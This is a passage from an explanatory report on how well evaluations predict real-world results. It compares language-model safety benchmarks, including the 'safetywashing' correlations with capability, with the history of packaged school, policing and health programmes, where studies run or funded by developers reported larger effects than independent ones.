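For the review, 29 experts read the papers that introduced the benchmarks. They found that 78.2% of the papers defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested, as is common for ideas like "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Just over half of the papers gave any evidence that their benchmark was valid.

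These figures cover language-model benchmarks in general, and only 8.1% of those were about alignment. The percentages may not apply to commercial suites, because the reviewers looked for research papers that introduced new benchmarks. Some of the coding was also subjective. When two reviewers read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 out of 1 after correcting for chance.

A benchmark can have a clear definition of what it tests and still measure something else. Desai and colleagues cite a question from BBQ, a test of social bias, in which Maria and John often go to the gym together and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Across the 53 models, BBQ accuracy correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias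 tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias score that companies report when they release a model.

Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks with the same format, such as multiple choice or free answers marked by a language model, tended to rank models similarly. Sharing a format predicted similar rankings better than testing the same concept did. They also found only weak agreement between many safety benchmarks on the same subject. They don't conclude that the benchmarks are badly made, because a broad idea like bias may have several parts that don't vary together. A good result on one bias test therefore gives a deployer only weak evidence of how the model would do on another.

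### Safety scores that follow general ability

Some safety scores rise because models become more capable in general. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues combined the results of 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each of 26 chat models. They then correlated the models' ranks on that score with their ranks on various safety benchmarks. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

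| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating different groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

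Ren and colleagues argue that benchmarks like the first two allow "safetywashing", in which a company presents an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety. They recommend that developers of new safety benchmarks report how closely their scores correlate with capability. The more capable models in this sample did worse on sycophancy, so the results don't show that all safety tests have this problem.

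The argument matters more for judging research progress than for buying a product. If a more capable model repeats fewer misconceptions, its users benefit whatever the cause. But a deployer could mistake the score for evidence about a different risk. A model can correctly label theft as wrong and still help someone write malware. The correlations also come from models of very different sizes, and might be much weaker among the few similar models on a buyer's shortlist.

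Desai and colleagues tested the idea on more benchmarks and newer models, and partly confirmed it. Model rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with rankings on capability tests than with rankings on other tests of the same safety concept. Tests of refusal and over-refusal were exceptions, so they probably measure something that a capability score would miss. The main findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after.

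### Official catalogues and faulty methods

Governments and international organisations also recommend tools for checking AI systems, and some, such as the OECD, list them in public catalogues. *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), published by the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group, reviewed 18 such tools from around the world. VentureBeat reported that 38% of them included "faulty fixes" (*Many AI governance tools include faulty AI fixes, report finds*).

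These were mostly problems with measuring fairness and explaining decisions. Some methods lacked ordinary quality checks, and others were unsuitable outside the setting they came from. A fairness formula designed for hiring, for instance, might give misleading results if a hospital used it to decide whom to treat first. IAPP's *The well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools* adds that some tools had not been thoroughly vetted before release, and that many lacked documentation of how they worked. Microsoft, IBM and Google, which build many of the systems that such tools measure, had developed or distributed some of the tools and techniques.

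The 38% shows that a tool's method needs checking even when the tool has official backing, but it isn't an error rate for suites like garak, which test for different problems. The World Privacy Forum has since published follow-ups on individual government tools, including one on how Canada's process for assessing algorithms has changed. The follow-ups don't establish whether the catalogues' publishers now check the tools they list.

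### Do good scores mean fewer incidents?

The most useful way to check a suite would be to see whether systems that score well on it cause less harm after release. Bean and colleagues count this kind of prediction as part of validity. But the studies of scanners, judges and benchmarks described above compare scores with human labels or with other scores, so they can't show whether high-scoring systems cause less harm.

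Researchers could test a suite directly by running it on many similar chatbots before release and then counting incidents per million messages for a year. They would have to allow for what each chatbot can do, since one that can send email can cause more damage than one that only answers questions. They would also have to look equally hard for incidents in every chatbot, because companies that care about safety may both score better and keep better logs, and better logs would make their chatbots appear to have more incidents.

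Repairs made before release would further complicate the comparison. If a developer fixes every failure the suite finds, the score rises to nearly 100%, and the remaining incidents will mostly come from problems the suite doesn't cover. The score from before the repairs might predict incidents better than the final one. A cloud provider that hosts thousands of customers' chatbots could probably collect both scores and the incident records more easily than any outside researcher.

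## What did independent evaluation show about packaged school programmes?

Since the 1990s, researchers have compared pupils' results in schools that adopted packaged programmes with results in other schools. AI evaluation suites still lack this kind of outcome test. Many of the programmes were whole-school reform models, in which an outside organisation supplies teaching methods, materials, training and management routines to change an entire school rather than one class or subject.

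### Buying a design for a whole school

Slavin (2007) tells the history of these models in *Comprehensive School Reform*. He co-developed the most widely used one, Success for All. A school that bought it got a reading curriculum with detailed teachers' manuals, regular assessments, one-to-one tutoring for young children who struggled with reading, and about 26 person-days of on-site training. Other developers left much more to the staff. James Comer, a psychiatrist at Yale, designed the School Development Program around teams of teachers and parents who planned their own changes. Most developers required a school's staff to vote for the model before adopting it, often by a large majority.

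In 1991 a group of business leaders founded New American Schools, a non-profit that paid teams to invent new school designs and spread them across the country. *Facing the Challenges of Whole-School Reform* (Berends, Bodilly and Kirby, 2002) reports that the non-profit received more than 600 proposals, funded 11 and had seven left when it started expanding in 1995. Ten jurisdictions, including Memphis, San Antonio and the state of Kentucky, agreed to have about 30% of their schools using a design within three years. In return, the non-profit promised them dramatic improvements in test scores. By 2001 the designs had spread to over 4,000 schools.

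Federal money helped packaged programmes spread. In 1998 Congress started a grant programme with $120 million for schools with many poor pupils and another $25 million open to any public school. Almost 3,000 schools received awards of at least $50,000, renewable for up to three years, according to ASCD's *The Path to Comprehensive School Reform*. The grants were meant for research-based reforms. More than half went to models that schools had put together themselves, but Slavin says that even schools without a grant learned that whole-school reform was a favoured use of other federal funds. New Jersey required schools in its 30 poorest districts to pick a model from a state list.

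The packages could be expensive. In *Comprehensive School Reform and Student Achievement*, Borman, Hewes and colleagues (2002) estimated first-year costs for a school of 500 pupils. The median model cost about $73,000 for materials, training and equipment, and Success for All could cost another $208,000 for staffing if the school couldn't reassign existing staff.

### Three strong ratings out of 24

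Five education associations, including the two main teachers' unions, paid the American Institutes for Research $90,000 to find out which schoolwide reform models worked. The institute published *An Educators' Guide to Schoolwide Reform* in February 1999, when about 8,300 schools were already using one of the 24 models it covered. The head of the school administrators' association said educators had previously relied on "the quality of the developers' advertising and the firmness of their handshakes". Olson (1999), in *Researchers Rate Whole-School Reform Models*, reported that only three models had strong evidence of raising achievement: Success for All, Direct Instruction and High Schools That Work. Eight had no rigorous research.

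The reviewers collected almost any document that reported pupils' results, then scored more than 130 studies on ten aspects of their methods, such as whether they had a comparison group and how many schools they covered. Only studies that scored well enough counted. A "strong" rating required at least four rigorous studies showing improvement, with statistically significant gains in at least three.

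Several developers objected. Henry Levin, whose Accelerated Schools model was rated "marginal", complained that the reviewers had dismissed evidence that a school's scores had risen over time, while giving anything with a comparison group "a gold standard". But scores can rise for many reasons, such as a new test that teachers have learned to prepare for, and a comparison group in the same district helps rule these out. A better objection was that many models were too new to have been studied well. Rebecca Herman, who directed the review, estimated that a school needs three years to put a model in place and researchers need two more to produce a decent study. At that pace, a model could spread to hundreds of schools before anyone had a sound result.

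The ratings did not improve when the same institute applied tougher rules in 2005. It reviewed 22 models for elementary schools and found "moderately strong" evidence for only two, according to *Report Critiques Evidence on School Improvement Models* (Viadero, 2005). Slavin identifies the two as Success for All and Direct Instruction.

### RAND follows the New American Schools designs

New American Schools hired the research organisation RAND to study its designs from the early trials onwards. Three years into the expansion, RAND had test results for 163 schools. Of these, 81 (50%) had gained relative to their district or state in maths and 76 (47%) had in reading. About half would probably have gained even if the designs had made no difference. These counts don't show the size of the gains, so they could miss a few large improvements, but they are far from the dramatic results that New American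 Schools had promised.

Two years in, only about half of the schools that RAND visited were carrying out the designs as well as the developers expected. Use of the designs varied more between teachers in the same school than between schools, although the designs were meant to get a whole school working in one way. The developers' fees made up less than a third of the cost, and much of the rest was teachers' time. Schools that dropped a design most often blamed a lack of money. The designs also kept changing as developers adapted them to local rules and tests.

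The results therefore don't show whether the designs would have worked if schools had followed them closely. But a district buying a package needs to know what will happen in its own schools, with ordinary teachers and a limited budget, and RAND's findings on that were discouraging. In San Antonio, where RAND studied classrooms in detail, early use of the designs had no significant effect on achievement. Memphis abandoned the approach soon after its leadership changed.

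Berends and colleagues blame many of the problems on expanding before the designs were ready. Developers needed sales to survive, and districts were under political pressure to adopt something. New American Schools paid for this research, which makes it less independent than a study with outside funding, but the organisation seems to have tolerated many unfavourable findings. Evaluations funded by a developer aren't always flattering, particularly when the evaluator has its own reputation to protect.

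### What 232 studies added up to

Researchers compare results from different tests by converting them into effect sizes. An effect size is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely pupils' scores are spread. If a test has a standard deviation of 100 points and pupils in a programme score on average 15 points more than similar pupils outside it, the effect size is 0.15. That would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 56th.

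Borman and colleagues combined 232 studies of 29 models. They calculated the average effect three times, each time keeping only the more trustworthy studies:

| Studies included | Average effect |
|---|---|
| All | 0.15 |
| Only those with a comparison group | 0.12 |
| Only those with a comparison group and no developer among the authors | 0.09 |

An effect of 0.09 is small but could be worth having if it applies to every pupil in a school. Results also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. Only three models met the highest standard, "strongest evidence of effectiveness", which required significant positive results and at least ten studies, including at least five outside comparisons. Another three were rated "highly promising" and six "promising". The other 17 were rated as in "greatest need for additional research", mostly because they had too few good studies.

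The table shows the three models in the top group and High Schools That Work, which had been rated strong in 1999.

| Model | All studies | With a comparison group | With a comparison group, by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Instruction | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Success for All | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| School Development Program | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| High Schools That Work | 0.30 | −0.06 | Too little evidence |

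Nearly all of the large body of research on High Schools That Work came from its developer and compared pupils' scores before and after the programme, with no comparison group. The one result with a comparison group was slightly negative, so Borman and colleagues put the model in the bottom category. One result isn't enough to show that the model does harm, but it makes the earlier "strong" rating look too generous.

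Success for All's effect was less than half as large, at 0.08, when outsiders did the study. Slavin gives a figure of 0.20, from the later journal version of the same analysis, but that includes the developers' own studies and a more elaborate version of the programme called Roots & Wings. The 0.08 would therefore have been more useful to a school deciding whether to buy the reading programme.

After adjusting for other differences between studies, Borman and colleagues found that developers' studies reported effects 0.16 larger than outsiders' studies did, a gap about as big as the average effect. The true gap could be larger, because they counted a study as the developer's only if one of the model's original developers was an author. A study that a developer paid someone else to run would have counted as an outsider's.

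Schools that had used a model for at least five years had larger effects, reaching 0.50 after eight years or more. This could be because the models take time to work, but disappointed schools also probably gave up early, which would leave mostly successful ones in the long-running group. Borman and colleagues thought both explanations had some merit.

Only seven of these studies, covering three models, were randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the programme, and none of them tested Success for All. In a later national trial of Success for All, researchers randomly assigned 35 schools to use the programme either in the early grades or in grades 3 to 5, so every school got the programme and also served as a comparison for the others. Pupils who had the programme in the early grades were ahead on all the reading measures by the end of second grade. The trial is much better evidence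 than most models ever had, but the programme's two developers were among its authors. Slavin also co-wrote a 2021 synthesis of research on the programme, listed in Best Evidence Encyclopedia's *Comprehensive School Reform*, which found the largest effect, 0.54, among low-achieving pupils.

By then the movement had long faded. The Bush administration proposed ending the federal grants after 2001, for reasons Slavin calls unclear, and Congress had agreed by 2004. Good evidence for a few models arrived just as the funding was ending, and it doesn't seem to have saved them. About 1,200 schools were still using Success for All in 2007.

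### The developer effect

The developers of whole-school reforms might have been unusual, so Rebecca Wolf and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University, including Slavin, looked for the same pattern in the What Works Clearinghouse. The US Department of Education launched this archive of education research in 2002. They analysed about 170 studies of reading and maths programmes, the earliest from 1984. All the studies compared pupils who had the programme with pupils who didn't, and all had passed the Clearinghouse's quality checks.

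The Hechinger Report covered an early version of the analysis in 2019. Independent researchers had conducted 96 of the studies, and the other 73 were linked to a company or person who created or sold the product. Unlike Borman and colleagues, the team counted a study as a developer's if the developer had paid for it. Many papers didn't disclose their funding, so Wolf often had to ask the researchers.

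On average, the developers' studies reported benefits 70% larger than independent studies did, so a programme with an effect of 0.10 in independent studies would typically show 0.17 in a developer's study. The team adjusted for other influences on the results, such as pupils' ages, study size and whether the programme involved tutoring, which tends to produce larger gains than a new whole-class curriculum.

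Developers' studies found larger effects than independent studies of the same programme, and better programmes can't explain that gap. In the early version of the paper, both developers and independent researchers had studied 18 of the programmes, and the developers' results were about 80% larger. The published version, *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020), puts the developers' results at 1.7 times the independent ones for the same programme.

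The Clearinghouse doesn't review a representative sample of all education research, so the exact ratio might differ elsewhere. Researchers who heard Wolf present the results weren't surprised. A 2016 study of maths programmes had found a similar gap.

Wolf and colleagues suggest several causes for the gap. The first is that developers don't publish their failures. A government or foundation that pays for a study usually expects a report even if the results are disappointing, whereas Wolf suspects that a company is more likely to call a failed trial a "pilot" and leave it unpublished. The team found some evidence that developers withhold bad results, but not enough to say how much of the gap this explains.

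A second cause is leaving pupils out. Timothy Shanahan, a reading specialist, recalled a study that dropped struggling pupils from the programme group if they didn't finish, but kept similar pupils in the comparison group. If each group has eight pupils who score 60 and two who score 30, both groups average 54. Dropping the two weakest pupils from the programme group raises its average to 60, so the programme appears to have raised scores by six points even if it had no effect. Wolf found that one developer's study had excluded pupils from the programme group after random assignment, which undoes much of the benefit of randomising.

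Developers also often write their own tests. All three practices can inflate results without anyone inventing data. Wolf thought there were some cases of fraud, but not "across the board". Researchers still disagree about how much of the gap is bias and how much comes from developers helping schools use their programmes well.

Registering a study's design and measures before it starts would make some of these practices easier to spot. The Society for Research on Educational Effectiveness opened a registry for such plans in 2018, but it can't force companies to register. Schools also sometimes have good reasons to change a plan halfway through the year.

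### Why a home-made test shows larger gains

Suppose a programme teaches children 20 science words, and its developer then tests them on those words. Children in the programme know 15 of them and the comparison group knows five. If a general vocabulary test had 100 words and only two were in the programme, the programme's pupils would score about one word higher than the comparison group, unless learning the 20 words had also helped them to learn others. Both results are accurate, but a school that wants better readers needs the result from the general test.

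Betsy Wolf and Erica Harbatkin (2023) measured how much the choice of test matters. They used 373 studies from the Clearinghouse with 1,553 effect sizes between them, covering reading, behaviour, and science, technology and maths. EdCentral summarises how they sorted the measures into four types:

| Who made the measure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| People with no stake in the programme | A whole subject, such as reading |
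| People with no stake in the programme | One part of a subject |
| The programme's developer | Whatever the developer chose |
| The researchers who ran the study | Whatever the researchers chose |

Effects were larger on average when the developer or the researchers had made the measure than when the measure was independent. The difference remained after adjusting for study quality and programme type, and it didn't seem to come from schools carrying out the programme more faithfully. The two kinds of measure overlapped only slightly in what they tested. A good result on a developer's test is therefore weak evidence that pupils will do better on the tests the authorities use to judge their school.

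Gilbert and Soland (2026), in *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes*, used pupils' answers to individual questions to study why tests made by researchers show larger effects than independent tests. The difference was 0.14 across 54 effect sizes from 32 randomised trials in countries including the US, India and Liberia.

One possible reason for the gap was that a programme helps a lot with a few questions and hardly at all with the rest. People who write the test and know the programme well may include more of the questions it helps with, even by accident. Gilbert and Soland cite another analysis in which removing a single question reduced a programme's effect by 40%. In their own data, allowing for this unevenness reduced the gap only from 0.14 to 0.12, so most of it remains unexplained.

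Independent tests also have a weakness, because they may not cover what a programme teaches. If a course on the solar system barely changes pupils' scores on a general reading test, that doesn't mean the course failed. RAND made a similar complaint about judging ambitious school designs by state tests of basic skills. Reporting results from both independent tests and tests made for the programme would solve much of this problem. If only the latter show a gain, buyers can see that pupils learned the material but have no evidence that it helped them more widely.

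### What large trials found

Public funders, mainly the Education Endowment Foundation in England and the National Center for Education Evaluation in the US, have since paid for many large trials in which someone other than the developer measures the results. Across 141 randomised trials funded by these two bodies, involving more than 1.2 million pupils, the average effect size was 0.06. Reviews of education research had usually put the typical effect size between 0.25 and 0.50.

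Many of these trials were also too imprecise to show whether the programme worked. The average margin of error was about ±0.15. With that margin, an estimated effect of 0.06 is consistent with anything from a slightly harmful programme (−0.09) to one that helps more than most whole-school models did (0.21). Even a trial with thousands of pupils can be this imprecise if it covers only a few dozen schools, because pupils in the same school share teachers and circumstances.

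The average may be low because the earlier research that inspired the programmes was wrong, because schools carried them out badly, or because the comparison schools were already doing something just as good. A low average doesn't mean that every programme failed. A programme that costs a few pounds per pupil and has an effect of 0.06 could be a better use of money than intensive tutoring with a larger effect. But an ordinary programme will probably produce smaller gains than its developer's brochure claims.

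Most buyers of educational software don't seem to ask for this kind of evidence. UNESCO's *Global Education Monitoring Report* (2023) cites a survey of teachers and administrators in 17 US states, only 11% of whom had requested peer-reviewed evidence before adopting a product. In the UK, only 7% of education technology companies had run randomised trials, and 12% had used third-party certification. Companies have little reason to pay for a trial that customers don't ask to see, especially when it may find an effect as small as 0.06.

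### The Clearinghouse and the four tiers

The What Works Clearinghouse was meant to spare schools the work of judging research themselves. Its reviewers check each study's design, and only a few designs, mainly randomised trials, can earn the top rating. A trial can lose that rating if too many pupils drop out.

The Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015 then tied some federal money to evidence. It defines four tiers:

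| Tier | What the Act requires |
|---|---|
| 1. Strong | At least one well-run randomised experiment with a significant positive effect |
| 2. Moderate | At least one well-run study with a comparison group that wasn't randomly assigned, with a significant positive effect |
| 3. Promising | At least one well-run study that finds a positive link and uses statistics to allow for differences between pupils |
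| 4. Demonstrates a rationale | A good reason, based on research, to expect a benefit, and an effort to study the results |

Struggling schools that receive federal improvement money have to spend it on programmes in the top three tiers. A state can give them a menu of programmes or let them choose. The Florida Center for Reading Research's *Guide for Identifying Evidence-Based Interventions for School Improvement* helps districts compare the evidence.

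The weakest part of this system is that it requires only "at least one" significant positive result. If a programme has no effect, each trial still has about a 2.5% chance of producing such a result by luck. Over ten trials, the chance of getting at least one is about 22%. The programme would stay in the top tier even if the other nine trials found no effect, because only significant negative results can override a positive one. A small early study can therefore count for as much as several larger ones that found no effect.

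Small studies also tend to overestimate effects. Even before accounting for pupils sharing classrooms, an effect has to be about 0.4 standard deviations to be statistically significant with 50 pupils in each group, compared with 0.09 with 1,000 in each group. A small study of a programme whose true effect is 0.1 will therefore either find nothing significant or report an effect about four times too large.

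The system has some protection against this. The department's guidance for the top two tiers calls for a large sample, normally at least 350 pupils, from more than one site. Since 2020 the Clearinghouse has given more weight to larger studies when it combines results. But programmes in the third tier qualify for the money with no minimum sample. The Act also has no rule about who pays for the study, so a developer's own trial can put its programme in the top tier. Given what Wolf and colleagues found in the Clearinghouse's archive, this gap seems at least as serious as the treatment of small studies.

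Other organisations run clearinghouses too, and their ratings often differ. *How Consistent Are Meanings of "Evidence-Based"?* (Wadhwa, Zheng and Cook, 2024) examined ratings of 1,359 education programmes, of which 83% had been rated by only one clearinghouse. Among the rest, the ratings were similar for only about 30%. A company can easily advertise its programme's best rating and leave out the others.

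Defenders can reply that clearinghouses disagree mainly because they set different standards, not because some misread the research. One may require a second successful study or effects that last for a year, while another accepts a single short trial. Reviews of whole-school reform differed in a similar way. Borman and colleagues placed the School Development Program in their top group, but the American Institutes for Research later rated its evidence only "moderate". This is a reasonable defence, but it doesn't help a head teacher who sees the words "evidence-based" and doesn't know which standard was used.

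In February 2025 the Department of Education cancelled many research contracts, including those that paid for Clearinghouse reviews, and the following month it laid off most of the staff of the institute that ran the Clearinghouse. The four tiers remained in place because they are part of the Act, so schools still had to show evidence for some of their purchases, but they had lost much of the public help in judging it.

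## What happened to other packaged programmes when outsiders tested them?

Police forces, youth courts, health services and hospitals have also adopted packaged programmes, often before anyone without a stake in them had tested them well. When outsiders tested them, they usually found smaller effects, and researchers still disagree about why.

### D.A.R.E. and its replacement

In D.A.R.E. (Drug Abuse Resistance Education), police officers visit classrooms to teach children to refuse drugs. It started in 1983 and became the most widely used drug-prevention programme in American schools. Researchers began evaluating it within a few years, and schools kept adopting it as disappointing results came in.

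*How effective is drug abuse resistance education?* (Ennett and colleagues, 1994) combined eight rigorous evaluations of D.A.R.E. The effect sizes for drug use ranged from 0.00 to 0.11, with an average of 0.06. *Project D.A.R.E. Outcome Effectiveness Revisited* (West and O'Neal, 2004) combined evaluations published in scientific journals and found an effect of 0.023, with a margin of error from −0.04 to 0.08. An effect of 0.023 would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 51st, and an effect of 0.08 would move them only to the 53rd. *A Multivariate Approach to a Meta-Analytic Review* (Pan and Bai, 2009) covered 20 studies and also found an effect below the usual threshold for "small".

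D.A.R.E. continued despite these findings. *D.A.R.E./keepin' it REAL elementary curriculum* (Hansen, Beamon and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 6,000 law enforcement agencies deliver D.A.R.E. programmes to over 1.2 million American pupils. Participating schools also get a trained officer and a link with the local police, which they may value regardless of whether the lessons reduce drug use.

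D.A.R.E. changed its curriculum after its scientific advisers recommended *keepin' it REAL* in 2012. That programme's developers had tested it in middle schools, and they then worked with D.A.R.E. staff to adapt it for fifth graders, who are mostly ten or eleven, so the existing evidence came from older children. Critics also argued that nobody had yet shown that police officers could deliver the lessons effectively.

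In 2018 D.A.R.E. America hired a university and the company Prevention Strategies to carry out what the contract called an independent evaluation. Hansen, the lead author, works for Prevention Strategies. The evaluation started with 6,122 pupils, but the pandemic disrupted it, and only 1,486 (24.3%) completed a usable survey a year later. In place of a comparison group of real children, it used an algorithm to estimate how each pupil would have behaved without the programme, based on the pupil's age and attitudes and on survey data from 25 older studies. By this method, the programme reduced drinking, drunkenness and vaping.

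The result depends heavily on the algorithm. In the paper's worked example, a girl's estimated chance of drinking without the programme rises from 1.20% to 4.61% in ten months. The algorithm estimated how drinking changes with age partly from the pupils' own answers before the lessons, when nearly all of them were about the same age. Many of the follow-up surveys took place during the pandemic, when children had fewer chances to drink with friends. If the pandemic made drinking rise more slowly than the algorithm predicted, the lessons would appear to have worked even if they had no effect.

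### Multisystemic Therapy at home and abroad

Multisystemic Therapy (MST) has a much better research record. Its therapists visit the families of young people with serious behaviour problems and work on parenting, friendships and school. The developers have run randomised trials of it since the 1980s.

Julia Littell's reviews questioned whether those trials, taken together, showed that MST works. In *Multisystemic Therapy for social, emotional, and behavioral problems in youth aged 10-17*, Littell, Campbell and colleagues (2005) found that the combined results tended to favour MST but were not significantly different from zero. They called the evidence inconclusive and found no sign of harm. According to Markham (2018), the review covered eight separate samples with a total of 1,230 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. MST's developers rejected the review's conclusion.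 They usually attribute weak results to therapists not following the model closely enough.

The next review, *Multisystemic Therapy® for social, emotional, and behavioural problems in youth* (Littell, Pigott and colleagues, 2021), covered 23 trials of Multisystemic Therapy (MST) with 3,987 families. MST's developers ran 13 of them, all in the US. Independent teams ran the other ten, with three in the US, three in the UK, and one each in Canada, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden. In the US trials, MST roughly halved the odds that a young person would be living away from home a year later, for example in care or custody. In the other countries it made no detectable difference.

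This looks like a developer effect, but it could also be a difference between countries. A family in Sweden that doesn't get MST may still get good help from social services, which leaves MST less to improve on. Every developer trial was American and most independent ones weren't, so either explanation would produce nearly the same pattern. Three independent American trials are too few to tell the two apart. Results also vary within Scandinavia, where MST showed benefits in a Norwegian trial but not in a Swedish one.

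An adviser's conclusion about MST can therefore depend on which review they read. The Youth Endowment Fund (2022), which funds and assesses work to prevent youth violence in England and Wales, based its earlier estimate of MST's impact on a single 2014 review. It later revised its report to include newer reviews and excluded any that a later edition had replaced.

### Who wrote the Triple P studies?

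Triple P (the Positive Parenting Program) is a family of parenting courses from the University of Queensland, which licenses a company to publish them. Wilson and colleagues (2012), in *How evidence-based is an 'evidence-based parenting program'?*, reviewed 33 studies that measured effects on children. In the 23 papers they could combine, mothers reported improvements in their children's behaviour with an effect size of 0.61, far larger than most school programmes achieve. Fathers reported a smaller improvement that wasn't statistically significant.

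The studies' design makes the mothers' figure hard to interpret. Most recruited volunteers through the media, and 31 of the 33 compared Triple P with a waiting list or no treatment. A mother who has given up several evenings to a course may rate her child more kindly afterwards, which a mother still waiting for help has little reason to do. Only five studies compared the two groups after the course had ended.

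By Wilson and colleagues' count, at least 30 of the 33 papers had an author with ties to Triple P. Nobody had registered any of the trials in advance, so readers couldn't check whether the researchers had left out outcomes they measured. Only two papers included a conflict-of-interest statement, so readers mostly wouldn't have known that some of the researchers had a stake in the result.

Triple P's founder, Matthew Sanders, and his colleagues disputed this in *A commentary on evidenced-based parenting programs* (Sanders, Pickering et al., 2012). They counted 140 outcome studies, 43% of which had no author from the University of Queensland. The other 57% did, and a researcher at another university can also have ties to the programme. They also argued that independent evaluators can be biased, for example by preferring a rival theory. That is a fair point, but evaluators who prefer a rival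 theory don't usually earn royalties from it.

Coyne and Kwakkenbos (2013) argued in *Triple P-Positive Parenting programs* that both sides had missed the main problem, which was that the trials were small. Only 4 of the 23 trials had at least 35 participants in each group. With 20 families in each group, an effect size has to be about 0.64 to be statistically significant. That is larger than the average Wilson and colleagues found, so the published trials may exaggerate the effect in the same way as small school studies.

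*Comparing apples and pears*, a defence of Triple P against a later critical study, cites 21 studies that used direct observations of children's behaviour, with an average effect of 0.50. These observations are a good answer to the worry about mothers' ratings, because the observers hadn't taken the course, but they don't address selective publication or small samples. Triple P probably helps parents who volunteer for it, at least for a while, but there is much less support for offering it to a whole population.

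### Home visiting and the official reviews

Reviews meant to protect buyers from one-sided evidence can be one-sided themselves, because reviewers choose which studies to include. Straight Talk on Evidence, a website that checks claims about social programmes, criticised a US Department of Health and Human Services review of home visiting, in which nurses or other staff regularly visit families with young children. It said the department had left out disappointing findings from high-quality randomised trials and included weaker studies likely to exaggerate the benefits. It argued that the department had therefore reached wrong conclusions about the long-term effects of several programmes.

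In this field, one missing trial can hide an important limit on where a programme works. The Nurse-Family Partnership, which sends nurses to first-time mothers on low incomes, did well in three American trials led by its developer. Researchers in England then randomly assigned about 1,600 teenage mothers to either the programme or the usual services alone. The programme did not improve any of the four main outcomes, which included smoking in late pregnancy and birth weight. As with MST, good ordinary services may explain the difference, since English mothers already get free care from midwives and health visitors.

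Reviewers can also mislead by reporting the wrong outcome from a trial they do include. Straight Talk on Evidence gives the example of New Chance, an American education and job-training programme for low-income young mothers. The What Works Clearinghouse said it had "potentially positive effects" on completing school. In the trial, the share of mothers who earned a certificate meant to be equivalent to a high-school diploma was 12 percentage points higher in the programme group than in the control group, but the share who earned an actual diploma was 3.5 points lower. Mothers in the programme were no more likely to find and keep a job or leave welfare, and their children were no readier for preschool.

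The Clearinghouse gave the preschool programme Head Start a similar rating for reading, equivalent to moving a child from the 50th percentile to the 63rd. That figure came from asking parents whether their child could recognise letters, count to 20, write his or her name and identify colours. When researchers tested the children's reading at the end of first and third grade, they found no significant effect. The original study had reported all of this, so a buyer who read it would have been better informed than one who trusted the rating.

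### Bias or better delivery?

As in schools, developers' studies of crime-prevention programmes tend to show larger effects. By 2005, 11 of the 12 meta-analyses that had examined the question had found larger effects when the evaluator was involved in the treatment. A further analysis of 300 randomised trials found consistently and substantially larger effects when evaluators had a great deal of influence over the treatment.

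Criminologists have two main explanations for the larger effects found when developers test their own programmes. On the "cynical" view, developers bias the design, analysis or reporting in their own favour, perhaps without meaning to. On the "high fidelity" view, a programme really works better when the people who invented it train the staff and correct their mistakes. If the high-fidelity view is right, a buyer might be able to get the larger effects by paying for the same supervision, whereas on the cynical view those effects were never real.

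Most trials can't separate the two, because developers who supervise the delivery usually run the evaluation too. Researchers would need to vary each role separately. With invented effect sizes, the results might look like this:

| Who supervises delivery | Who evaluates | Effect if delivery explains the gap | Effect if bias explains the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Developer | 0.40 | 0.40 |
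| Developer | Outsiders | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Local staff | Developer | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Local staff | Outsiders | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The trials in the second row are the most useful. In these, the developer trains and supervises the staff, but outsiders assign participants, measure outcomes and analyse the data. Registering trials would also help, because readers could see whether developers change their planned outcomes more often than outsiders do. Researchers can also measure how closely each site in a trial follows the programme. If poor delivery explains weak results, the sites that follow it most closely should do best.

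The existing evidence is mixed. In MST's early trials, the average effect was 0.81 when graduate students delivered the therapy under close supervision and 0.26 when ordinary community therapists did. This favours the high-fidelity view, but early trials also tend to be small, and small trials overstate effects.

Reconnecting Youth, an American programme for high-school pupils at risk of dropping out, is a clear case against blaming poor delivery for disappointing independent findings. Its developers had reported good results, but independent evaluators found that it increased harmful behaviour. The harm was greater where staff followed the programme more closely, so better delivery would have made things worse. The developers' original study wasn't randomised and had serious flaws, so its weak design could explain the favourable result without any deliberate slanting.

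Independent evaluators of Triple P and of two school programmes, the Olweus anti-bullying programme and the drug-prevention course Project ALERT, also found much smaller effects than the developers had. A 2009 review of this literature concluded only that researchers could not yet rule out a substantial bias from conflicts of interest.

Two criminologists replied that the pattern could have other causes. Developers may choose to work with organisations they already know are competent, so the sites would differ before the programme began. Some independent evaluators may also want to build a reputation by discrediting a famous programme, while a scrupulous developer may look especially hard for harm. The critics described one case in which independent evaluations were more favourable than the developers' own. These cautions are reasonable, but one exception is weak evidence against a pattern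 found in 11 of 12 meta-analyses.

Both explanations are probably partly right, but a buyer doesn't need to know how much each one contributes. Most sites won't have the developer on hand, so the independent result from ordinary sites is the better forecast for them.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems supplies electronic health records to American hospitals. In 2018 it released a model that uses those records to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model scored each patient's risk every 15 minutes and could alert staff when the score was high. By 2021, 170 customers representing hundreds of hospitals were using it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

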